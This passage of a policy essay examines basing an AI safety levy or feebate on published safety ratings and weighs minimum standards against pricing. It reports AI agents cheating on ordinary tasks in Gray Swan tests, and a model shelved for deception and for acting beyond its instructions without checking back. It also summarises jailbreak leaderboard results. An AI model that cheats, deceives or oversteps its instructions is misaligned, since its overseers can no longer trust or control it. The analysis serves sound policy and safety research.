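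Security audits suit a levy better in some ways. An auditor can check who has access to a model's files, try to break in, and return to see whether the company has fixed any problems. The result doesn't depend on whether the model behaves differently when tested. But customers can still get dangerous help from a well-guarded model. Audits also make little sense for developers that publish their model files, since they have nothing left to protect. The regulator would have to leave security out of their score or give them the worst mark for it, and that choice could determine whether they paid the levy or received a rebate.

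Completed tests are the easiest to verify. Developers would run many cheap tests if each one earned them money, so the regulator would have to set the list of tests that count. The bad default score suggested earlier for foreign developers that refuse access could also apply to any model without a valid test. The tests would be valuable mainly for the information they produce, as Sweden's compulsory monitors may have been.

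To combine these counts in one levy, a regulator would have to decide how many unsafe answers equal one security weakness or one incident. Parliament had to choose only one price for NOx, and a mistake in that price didn't change which plants were cleaner than average. Changing the weights for the AI counts could turn a developer that pays into one that receives money.

The counts would also tend to give too much weight to failures that hurt a company's own customers. These failures are often frequent and visible, so they are easy to count, but companies already have some reason to prevent them. The four measures are worst at capturing rare harms to outsiders, where a levy would add most to companies' existing incentives.

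## Whether published safety ratings could carry a levy

Several organisations already publish safety scores for AI developers or their models, so a regulator could in principle base a levy on one of them. The ratings mostly place Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ahead of the rest, but they are much less reliable for ranking the other companies. It is also unclear which companies would pay, because that depends on which ones are rated and how much weight each gets.

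### Promises, conduct and test results

Some ratings score only what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study done at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the documents in which 12 companies describe how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted mainly from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "may consider". Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

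This method can't detect a bad process that is well described, or a company's broken promise. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report of a model's test results, although xAI had committed in its framework to sharing such results.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also looks at conduct. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, rated nine companies in its Summer 2026 edition on 37 indicators in six domains, ranging from safety incidents and military work to protection for whistleblowers. Its staff gathered evidence from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero), and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute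 averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

Other ratings are based on direct tests of the models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models. It found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 each cost less than $300 to break, and $58 was enough to break Grok in every domain tested.

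Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a broader index on 1 December. The index combines five evaluations of whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, and gives more weight to the refusals. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. The testers access proprietary models through the developer's own service but run open-weight models locally without separate safety filters. Leaving out the filters is a reasonable way to imitate a determined attacker, but a levy based on the index would give open-weight developers no credit for filters on their own hosted services.

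### How far the ratings agree

Only five companies appear in both the institute's index and the SaferAI scoring, and FAR.AI tested models from four of them. The table ranks these five against one another.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, Winter 2025 | Future of Life Institute, Summer 2026 | Stelling and colleagues | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | joint 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | joint 1 |
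| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Meta | 5 | 4 | 3 | not tested |
| xAI | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about zero when they are unrelated. The SaferAI scoring has a correlation of 0.9 with the institute's Summer 2026 index and 0.7 with the Winter 2025 index, which came out at about the same time as the scoring. FAR.AI's ranking has a correlation of 0.95 with the Summer index.

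These figures are high, but they rest on five companies or fewer. Two random rankings of five companies would agree at 0.7 or better about one time in nine. The institute also took its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the evidence, from SaferAI, so the two ratings aren't fully independent. This overlap doesn't seem to explain the agreement, because the companies stay in the same order if we leave out that domain and average the published grades for the other five domains.

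The ratings differ on Meta and Google DeepMind because they count different things. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20% because Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind's left more to the company's discretion. They report that AI Lab Watch, a project that also looked at companies' wider safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

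The same split appears inside the Future of Life Institute index. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers, have published no safety framework and got a D- in that domain. Both got a C- for current harms, which covers benchmark results, safety incidents and military use. Meta got a C- for its framework and a D- for current harms. In a feebate on equal-sized companies, Meta would receive money if the framework grade set the payments and pay if the current harms grade did, while Z.ai and Alibaba would do the reverse.

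The grades in these two domains have a rank correlation of about 0.7 across all nine companies, but close to zero among the six below the top three. At least outside the leading group, then, a company that writes a better framework than its peers does not reliably do less harm.

### What changed in seven months

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December 2025 and covered eight of the nine companies.

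| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 | – |

The top three barely moved. The other five were so close together in December that small changes could reorder them, and some changes were large. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The rank correlation between the two editions is 0.79 for all eight companies but only 0.1 for the bottom five.

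The institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use to the current harms domain. At the same time, two reviewers left the panel and one joined. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer the survey, while Meta, which had not answered for the Winter edition, did.

The new indicators can't explain much of xAI's fall. xAI already had an F for current harms in December, which means it scored below 0.7. Even a drop from just under 0.7 to zero would have taken only about 0.12 off its overall score, less than a quarter of what it lost. Its grades fell most in governance, from D to F, and in information sharing, from C to D. Answering the survey counts as an indicator of information sharing, and the survey also asks about whistleblowing policies, which fall under governance. Meta's grades rose in both domains. This suggests that the survey mattered, but it can't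 be the only cause, because DeepSeek didn't answer it in either edition and lost even more than xAI.

A levy could give a bad default score to a developer that doesn't provide information, but the regulator would want to state that penalty in the rules. Readers of the index can't tell how much of xAI's lower score reflects worse safety and how much reflects missing information.

Fixed criteria seem to give steadier results. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that SaferAI had already scored frameworks on 65 criteria in July 2025. No score for the five companies in the first table changed by more than two percentage points between that round and the later one, possibly in part because companies don't rewrite these documents often.

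Scores for model behaviour can move much faster. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, gave xAI's Grok 4.3 a security score of 16.25, compared with 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. In August, F5 Labs listed Grok 4.3 at 70.28 and a newer, more capable xAI model at 45.20. A change in the model, its filters or the test could cause a jump like that. Under a levy based on these scores, xAI's bill would have depended heavily on which month's score the regulator used.

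### Putting the scores through a feebate

Of these ratings, only the institute's index covers conduct as well as promises and test results, so it is the natural one to try. A higher score on this index means a safer company, so companies that score above the average receive money.

If all nine companies were the same size and each grade point were worth $100 million, Anthropic would receive $139 million, OpenAI $101 million and Google DeepMind $74 million. Meta, whose score of 1.32 is just above the average of 1.27, would receive about $5 million. Mistral would pay $94 million and DeepSeek $80 million.

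Mistral was new to the index in this edition. Without it, the average of the remaining eight companies would be 1.39 and Meta would pay $7 million, even though nothing about Meta had changed. The institute chose companies mainly by how capable their models were, but it also wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. That is sensible for a public report, but a levy would need a legal definition of which companies belong in the pool.

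Rounding has a similar effect. The Future of Life Institute publishes only letter grades for the six domains and appears to round down. Converting the letters back into numbers gives Meta an average of 1.05 and the nine companies an average of 1.08, so Meta would pay even with Mistral in the pool. The report also lists OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 as a C in its scorecard and a C+ in its text, a discrepancy that would be worth $30 million if the levy used letters.

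A real levy would give larger companies more weight, which changes the result far more. The next table shows how many grade points each company is above or below the average under different weights. It uses the revenue, business spending and web visits given earlier for the leading developers. The companies making up the remaining 12% of business spending and 7% of visits are assumed to score 0.75, the average of the six lowest-rated companies.

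| Companies and weights | Average | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine companies, equal weights | 1.27 | +1.39 | +1.01 | +0.74 | +0.05 |
| The same without Mistral | 1.39 | +1.27 | +0.89 | +0.62 | −0.07 |
| Whole market, by web visits | 2.15 | +0.51 | +0.13 | −0.14 | −0.83 |
| Whole market, by business spending | 2.19 | +0.47 | +0.09 | −0.18 | −0.87 |
| Top three only, by business spending | 2.39 | +0.27 | −0.11 | −0.38 | – |
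| Anthropic and OpenAI only, by revenue | 2.52 | +0.14 | −0.24 | – | – |

The three highest-rated companies also have most of the market, so they pull the average up to their own level. As a result, Google DeepMind pays even though it has the third-best score of nine. OpenAI, with the second-best score, pays if the scheme covers only the leaders. Anthropic always receives money because it has the highest score, but its rebate per dollar of revenue is about a tenth as large in the last row as in the first.

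The index can separate the top three from the rest, but with realistic weights it also has to measure the gaps between the top three, which are only a few tenths of a grade point.

A different problem with the model tests is how to turn their results into a scale. FAR.AI's figures are $14,000 for each of the two strongest models, $300 for Gemini and $58 for Grok. With equal weights again, xAI would pay only about 4% more than Google if the score is the cost in dollars, but about twice as much if each tenfold increase in cost earns the same number of points. Neither scale has an obvious connection to risk. The $14,000 is also a lower bound, so the test can't show how far ahead the top two models are or which of them is safer.

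Because companies sell several models, a company's score would also depend on how much weight each model got. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety results model by model, tests how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Two Google models with reports dated six days apart, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. Google's score could fall anywhere between those two rates, though both are far worse than the 0.8% and 1.1% of OpenAI's two newest models.

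### The case for using the ratings anyway

A lot of money already depends on imperfect scores. Lenders charge more to borrowers with poor credit ratings, although the rating agencies have made serious mistakes, and universities award scholarships based on marks that another examiner might have set differently. A levy would not need perfect scores either. If the errors were random, a company would be about as likely to pay too little as too much in any year, and it would still gain on average by becoming safer.

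The gaps between scores at the top of the institute's index also changed little. Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.36 points in December and 0.38 in July, and OpenAI led Google DeepMind by 0.23 and then 0.27. This may partly be because mostly the same people graded both editions, but we wouldn't expect such steady gaps if the grades were arbitrary.

A regulator could rely on the index only for its clearest result, the large gap between third and fourth place. With a pivot point fixed at 1.65, the same three companies would have received money in both editions, and no company would have scored within 0.3 points of it. But the leaders are so large that the scheme would run a deficit. With the business-spending weights and a rate of 1% of revenue per grade point, the state would pay out about 0.5% of the industry's revenue each year, and the leaders would receive rebates for grades of C and C+.

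AI safety ratings are harder to check than credit ratings. Lenders can check a rating agency's record against thousands of loans, some of which default every year, but nobody can check an AI safety rating in this way against the disasters it is mainly meant to prevent. Errors in the institute's grades also have less chance to even out than errors in exam marks, because students sit many exams, usually with several examiners, while the institute has graded nine companies about twice a year.

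Errors that favour particular behaviour don't even out. A company that can raise its score by answering a survey will do so. It could also raise its framework score by copying its peers. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company which adopted the best provision any of its peers had on each criterion would score 54%. If Cohere did this on paper and changed nothing else, the equally weighted average of the 12 companies would rise from 19% to 23%. Cohere would go from the largest payer to the largest recipient, and Meta and Google DeepMind would go from receiving money to paying. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but a levy could pay it far more than that for making the promise.

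### What a rating would need before money depended on it

A levy based on these ratings would first require a published measure of how much the reviewers disagree. The Future of Life Institute says not every reviewer graded every domain. If three people graded a domain, one of them could have turned Meta's $5 million rebate into a charge by lowering one grade from, say, a B to a C. Confidential grades protect reviewers from pressure, but the institute could publish the spread of grades without names.

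A regulator that knew the spread could leave a neutral band around the average, as France did in 2008. If the band extended 0.2 points on each side and the average were weighted by business spending, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would neither pay nor receive money. Payments should start from zero at the edge of the band to avoid the steps in France's schedule.

The weights would have to be public too. Each domain of the index counts for one sixth, but existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If reviewers weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, one on existential safety would count two and a half times as much as one on information sharing. But reviewers choose their own weights, so a company can't predict what an improvement would be worth. SaferAI publishes its weights, which makes the reward clearer but also makes it easier for companies to optimize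 for the score.

Someone would also have to audit the evidence. The institute says it can't independently verify what companies report and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model files, because companies rarely disclose this. These limits may be acceptable for an index that only affects reputations, but a tax would need audits and penalties like Sweden's.

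Companies would need a way to appeal, which requires reasons they can dispute. Stelling and colleagues come closest to providing these. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they publish a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. They admit that reasonable people could score some passages differently, and an appeal body could decide such cases one by one. A company that objects to its grade in the Future of Life Institute index can email feedback and corrections, but it would have little to argue against because each grade is an expert's overall judgement of a whole domain.

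Finally, the rater would have to be independent of the companies and of campaigns about them. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, the company it ranked third. Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of risks that it drew up with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both develop AI models. Such partners bring useful expertise but also have an interest in which risks count.

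The institute has a different kind of conflict, because it rates companies partly on their political positions. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be made safe. Another covers companies' positions on AI safety laws. A campaigning organisation can fairly report on these positions, but a government that based a tax partly on them could expect to lose in court in many countries.

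Gray Swan already has some of the procedures a levy would require. It keeps its test questions private so they stay out of training data, has a written independence policy, accepts error reports and logs changes. But it measures only how models behave in tests, so a regulator would still need separate audits of security and internal use.

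## Whether to price relative performance or limit the total risk

A feebate rewards developers for being safer than their competitors, so it would pay some of them even if every developer were dangerous. A legal limit can keep the worst models off the market, but it gives developers no reason to do better than it requires. Economic theory supports setting a limit when harm rises steeply past some point, and comparing firms when nobody knows what they can achieve. AI may well meet both conditions, which is an argument for combining a minimum standard with a feebate above it.

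### What a relative charge leaves out

In the example with four AI developers, the average risk score was 40, and W received $200 million for scoring 30. If every score rose by 30 points, W would still receive $200 million for scoring 60, because only its distance from the average counts. Under a plain tax at the same rate, the four developers' combined bill would rise from $2 billion to $3.5 billion.

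With today's ratings, a feebate could pay companies that have poor safety grades. The best overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index is Anthropic's C+. For existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F, and the reviewers called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". If payments depended only on this domain, at $100 million per grade point, and all nine companies were the same size, Anthropic and OpenAI would each receive about $90 million and Google DeepMind about $60 million.

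A refund by output also encourages growth. If the industry's revenue tripled while its average score fell from 40 to 20, total risk would rise by half, even though the levy would seem to be working well. This assumes that the score measures risk per unit of use and that use grows in line with revenue. In Sweden, NOx per unit of energy halved by 2007, but total emissions fell by only about 9%. In France, the extra car sales may have outweighed the benefit of cleaner cars.

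Fixing the pivot point at 40 would solve the first problem, because all four developers would pay more if they all got worse. It would not limit growth, since a developer with a score below 40 would receive more in rebates the more it sold.

### When a limit does better than a price

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman 1974) compares setting a price with setting a limit when the regulator doesn't know what it will cost firms to comply. If the regulator knew the cost, the choice wouldn't matter, because it could set a price that led firms to the same amount as any limit. When the cost is uncertain, the regulator can be sure of the amount only by setting a limit, which leaves the cost uncertain.

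Let c be how fast the cost of each further unit of safety rises, b how fast its benefit falls, and σ² the variance of the error in the regulator's cost estimate. On average, a price is better than a limit by

σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

A price does better if c is larger than b, and a limit does better if b is larger.

Suppose a regulator wants developers to remove 10 units of risk. It expects each unit to cost $10 million more than the last, with the tenth costing $100 million, which is also that unit's value to the public. True costs are equally likely to be $20 million per unit higher or lower than expected. At a price of $100 million per unit, developers remove 8 units if costs are high and 12 if they are low. Under a limit, they remove 10 in either case. The table shows how far each approach falls short of the ideal.

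| How fast the benefit of another unit falls | Ideal reduction (units) | Average loss with a price | Average loss with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million per unit | 8.3 or 11.7 | $0.7 million | $16.7 million |
| $40 million per unit | 9.6 or 10.4 | $64 million | $4 million |

In the first row, it hardly matters to the public whether developers remove 8 units or 12, so it makes sense to let them do less when costs are high. Wang and colleagues relied on a similar assumption about carbon to argue for a feebate over a tradable standard. In the second row, missing the target by two units does serious harm. Weitzman gives the extreme example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight could bring too few planes, which would be a disaster, so it is better to order the flights even if some cost more than necessary.

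### Does catastrophic AI risk fit the rule?

Whether a price or a limit is better depends on what the regulator controls. Suppose it could directly price the probability of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. Each extra tenth of a percentage point would add $10 billion of expected damage, whether the probability started at 0.1% or 5%. Because expected damage rises in proportion to the probability, the rule favours a price.

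Nobody can measure that probability well enough to tax it, so a regulator would have to control something else, such as what models are able to do. Harm could rise steeply as those capabilities increase. OpenAI calls a model's cyber capabilities "critical" if it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Many more people could carry out a serious attack with a model just past that level than with one just short of it, which is useful mainly to experts. A jump in risk at that point is plausible, though nobody has measured one.

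Weitzman's formula also assumes that the costs and benefits of reducing risk vary independently. In AI they may rise together, because more capable models are probably both more dangerous and harder to make safe. Under a price, developers would then reduce risk less when doing so mattered most. Weitzman shows that a limit is favoured when costs and benefits rise together.

The case for a price is stronger when there are many firms, because a price leads those with low costs to make more of the reductions. In the second row of the table, a price would do as well as separate limits with four equal developers whose costs varied independently, and better with more. But the leading AI developers use similar methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together, which would make this advantage smaller.

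The formula is an approximation for small errors in a single period, so it is a poor guide to losses on the scale of a catastrophe. Baldursson (2004) also notes that Weitzman's set-up is static. A regulator can correct a mistaken price the following year, but the correction would not reverse a catastrophe that had already happened.

Ease of measurement may matter more than these other considerations. Weitzman points out that a price works less well where a pass-fail test is easy but measuring an exact amount is difficult. For example, it is hard to measure how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but fairly easy to check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Similarly, for many AI safeguards, such as misuse filters, it is easier to check that the safeguard is in place than to measure how much risk remains.

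### The case for comparing developers with each other

A regulator that sets a limit or a fixed pivot has to decide in advance what developers should be able to achieve, which it can avoid by comparing them with their competitors. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, study the same problem in pay. An employer sees what workers produce but can't tell how much of it is due to luck. If two workers compete for a prize, any luck they share, such as a bad year for the whole company or an unusually strict supervisor, affects both and doesn't change who wins.

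Comparing two developers cancels the error they share, but it also makes each one's result depend on the other's luck. Suppose a safety test has a typical error (standard deviation) of 5 points for each developer separately, plus an error of 10 points that all developers share. A single score is then typically off by about 11 points, while the difference between two scores is off by about 7. If the shared error is 2 points instead of 10, a single score is off by about 5 and the difference is still off by about 7, so the comparison adds more error than it removes.

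*A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* (Green and Stokey 1983) proves that tournaments do worse than individual contracts if there are no shared shocks, and better if those shocks vary enough. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom 1981) concludes that "Competition per se is worthless", and that comparing workers helps only by giving the employer better information. Green and Stokey report that Holmstrom also shows that each worker's pay needs to depend only on the worker's own output and the group's average, which is the same form as a feebate with a moving pivot.

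Shared errors are common in AI testing. With a fixed pivot, a harder test that raises every developer's score also raises every developer's bill. A moving pivot cancels any increase that is the same for all developers.

But these models are about judging effort, and a regulator also needs to know how dangerous AI is. If someone publishes a new jailbreak that works on every model, the developers may not be to blame, but the public is less safe. A moving pivot ignores this change, just as it would ignore a harder test.

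Lazear and Rosen's tournaments are also practical because they pay by rank alone, which can be much easier to observe than each worker's exact output. That might suit AI ratings, which have ranked the top three companies consistently but don't reliably measure the gaps between them. A levy could pay fixed prizes for first, second and third place. However, a company far ahead of its nearest rival would gain nothing by improving, and one far behind would have little hope of catching up. Lazear and Rosen find that contests between workers of unequal ability usually lead one group to invest too much and the other too little. A feebate avoids this because every point in the ratings changes what a company pays, but it needs ratings that measure the gaps reliably.

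### Limits already in use

The most detailed absolute limits for AI are those companies have set for themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published policies for testing their models for severe risks and adding protections. In practice, reaching a threshold can mean stronger safeguards instead of a ban. OpenAI paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra over cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It released the model on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity, and reports that OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

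Later that month, OpenAI did stop a release. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that people expected a major improvement at working without human help, so the decision probably cost OpenAI some revenue.

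A feebate alone would have let OpenAI release the model and pay. At the rate in the earlier examples, a score 10 points worse costs a developer at most 1% of its revenue, so the release would have been worthwhile if it added more than that to OpenAI's profits. A higher rate would make such releases less attractive, but a regulator could never be sure that the rate was high enough.

A company can also weaken its own limits. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, so a reader more sympathetic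 to the companies might judge the changes less harshly. Outsiders also find it hard to check whether companies keep their remaining commitments, according to the Australian Government's *Second key update*, a summary of findings from the International AI Safety Report.

The companies set these conditions because the less careful developers may take the lead if only the more careful ones pause. But a pledge that depends on what competitors do has the same gap as the feebate formula, because if every company crosses the line together, none has broken its pledge. The heads of several companies have said they would support a joint pause. The institute points out that these offers would take effect only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. The companies have not defined what would trigger a pause or who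 would decide.

A legal limit solves this problem among the companies it covers, because none of them has to trust the others to go first. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The fine works partly like a price, because a company could decide that breaking the rules was worth the fine, and only restricting market access can stop a company that is willing to pay it.

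The United States has also stopped a model. The institute reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026, under an export-control directive that cited national security. A regulator can act quickly with such an order, but other developers can't learn from it in advance what they have to achieve, as they could from a published standard.

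### A minimum standard with a feebate above it

Sweden's NOx charge works alongside emission limits, and Faivre and Cen likewise see AI taxes as an addition to other rules.

Lazear and Rosen similarly suggest paying workers by output above a minimum standard and a flat amount below it, which they consider better than either method alone. Some mistakes are so expensive that the worker could never pay for them, so no piece rate can fully account for them. An AI developer couldn't pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe either. The regulator could also choose between a limit and a price for each type of harm, as Weitzman suggests for fishing, where a quota might suit a large lake and a price might suit a small pond. It could set a limit on help with biological weapons and use a feebate for more frequent, less serious failures.

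A minimum standard changes the feebate's payments. If no developer could have a risk score above 40, X, Y and Z in the earlier example would all have to lower their scores to 40, and the average would fall to 36.

| Developer | Score before | Net result before | Score with the standard | Net result with the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 30 | receives $200 million | 30 | receives $120 million |
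| X | 45 | pays $75 million | 40 | pays $60 million |
| Y | 50 | pays $100 million | 40 | pays $40 million |
| Z | 45 | pays $25 million | 40 | pays $20 million |

W loses $80 million because its rivals have improved. The safest developer could therefore have a reason to oppose a strict standard, but it might also win customers from rivals that had to raise prices or withdraw a model.

The standard has to apply to each developer separately. An attacker whom one model refuses can try another, so security depends heavily on the weakest model within reach, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues. Improving the strongest model further would raise the industry's average without stopping that attacker. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* reaches a related theoretical conclusion that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't perfect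 substitutes, and one developer's excellent filters are a poor substitute for another's missing ones.

### A standard based on what competitors already do

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards that avoids guessing what is achievable, because developers can meet it with publicly described defences that several of their competitors already use. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, which can combine into more than 100 million attacks. To meet the standard, a model's safeguards must prevent any known or easily found attack of this kind from reliably getting help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

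The four models in FAR.AI's ranking were tested with 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 18 universal jailbreaks in the random test and 231 in the expert test, and Grok 4.5 had 63 and 385. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had none in either test, so the other two models fell short of an achievable standard.

The results also support separate standards for each kind of risk, because an average could hide mixed results. The experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in xAI's older Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found about as many in the newer model as in the older one, or more.

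The standard leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which are often more powerful. It also can't be stricter than the best current practice, which may be too weak. Timm and colleagues stress that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure, and they plan to update it as attacks and defences change. A regulator that adopted it would need to keep it from becoming easier just because the whole industry had cut back on safeguards, or the standard would have the same gap as a moving pivot.

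There is also less agreement about other tests. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or to compare them across companies. It recommends shared benchmarks that also report how often models refuse harmless requests. A feebate that applies above the standard would need such measures to rank the models that pass FAR.AI's test.

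### Standards set too low

A weak standard can do more harm than no standard. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The creator first decides how much safety to build in, and the specialist can then add more. Safer products bring in more revenue, which the two companies share.

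In a simple version of the model, each unit of safety in the final product brings each company 1 unit of revenue, and adding x units costs a company x². Without regulation, each company adds half a unit.

| Minimum standard | Safety added by creator | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
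| 1.2 for the specialist only | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 for the creator, 1.2 for the specialist | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In the second row, the creator knows that the specialist must reach 0.8 regardless, so the creator adds no safety and leaves it all to the specialist. The final product is less safe than it was without a standard. In the last row, both companies have to contribute to safety, and both earn more than they did without regulation, when each added too little because half of the benefit went to the other.

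Laufer and colleagues find that weak standards for specialists backfire under a wide range of assumptions, but their model covers only safety that customers will pay for. The finding is less relevant to catastrophic risks, where neither company may have had much reason to invest in safety to begin with. It is still a good reason not to regulate only the businesses that use AI models.

A feebate could prevent the problem in the second row. If the creator also earned a little over 0.1 for each unit of safety it added, it would do better to invest in safety than to leave it all to the specialist, and the final product would be safer than with no regulation. This assumes that the creator is a small part of the refund pool. A feebate could also help if developers treated meeting a minimum standard as permission to do no more, as some firms may treat paying a tax as permission to carry on as before.

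### Limiting the total

A minimum standard and a feebate both control risk per unit of use, so total risk could still grow with the industry. As Norway's approach to NOx suggests, an AI levy could include a ceiling on the industry's total risk, and the state could keep the refund in any year when developers exceeded it. In the four-developer example, W would then pay $600 million instead of receiving $200 million.

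The threat would give developers a shared reason to improve, which an ordinary refund does not, and less reason to agree to do nothing. It might also work better than in Norway, where each of several hundred firms has little effect on total emissions. But W could lose its refund because its rivals grew, and a developer that expected the industry to miss the target anyway would have less reason to hold back.

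The ceiling would also require a better measure of risk. A feebate needs only the gaps between scores, but to add up total risk, a regulator would have to know which score means no risk. The regulator could instead limit something easier to count, such as computing power, but two developers can use the same amount and create very different risks.
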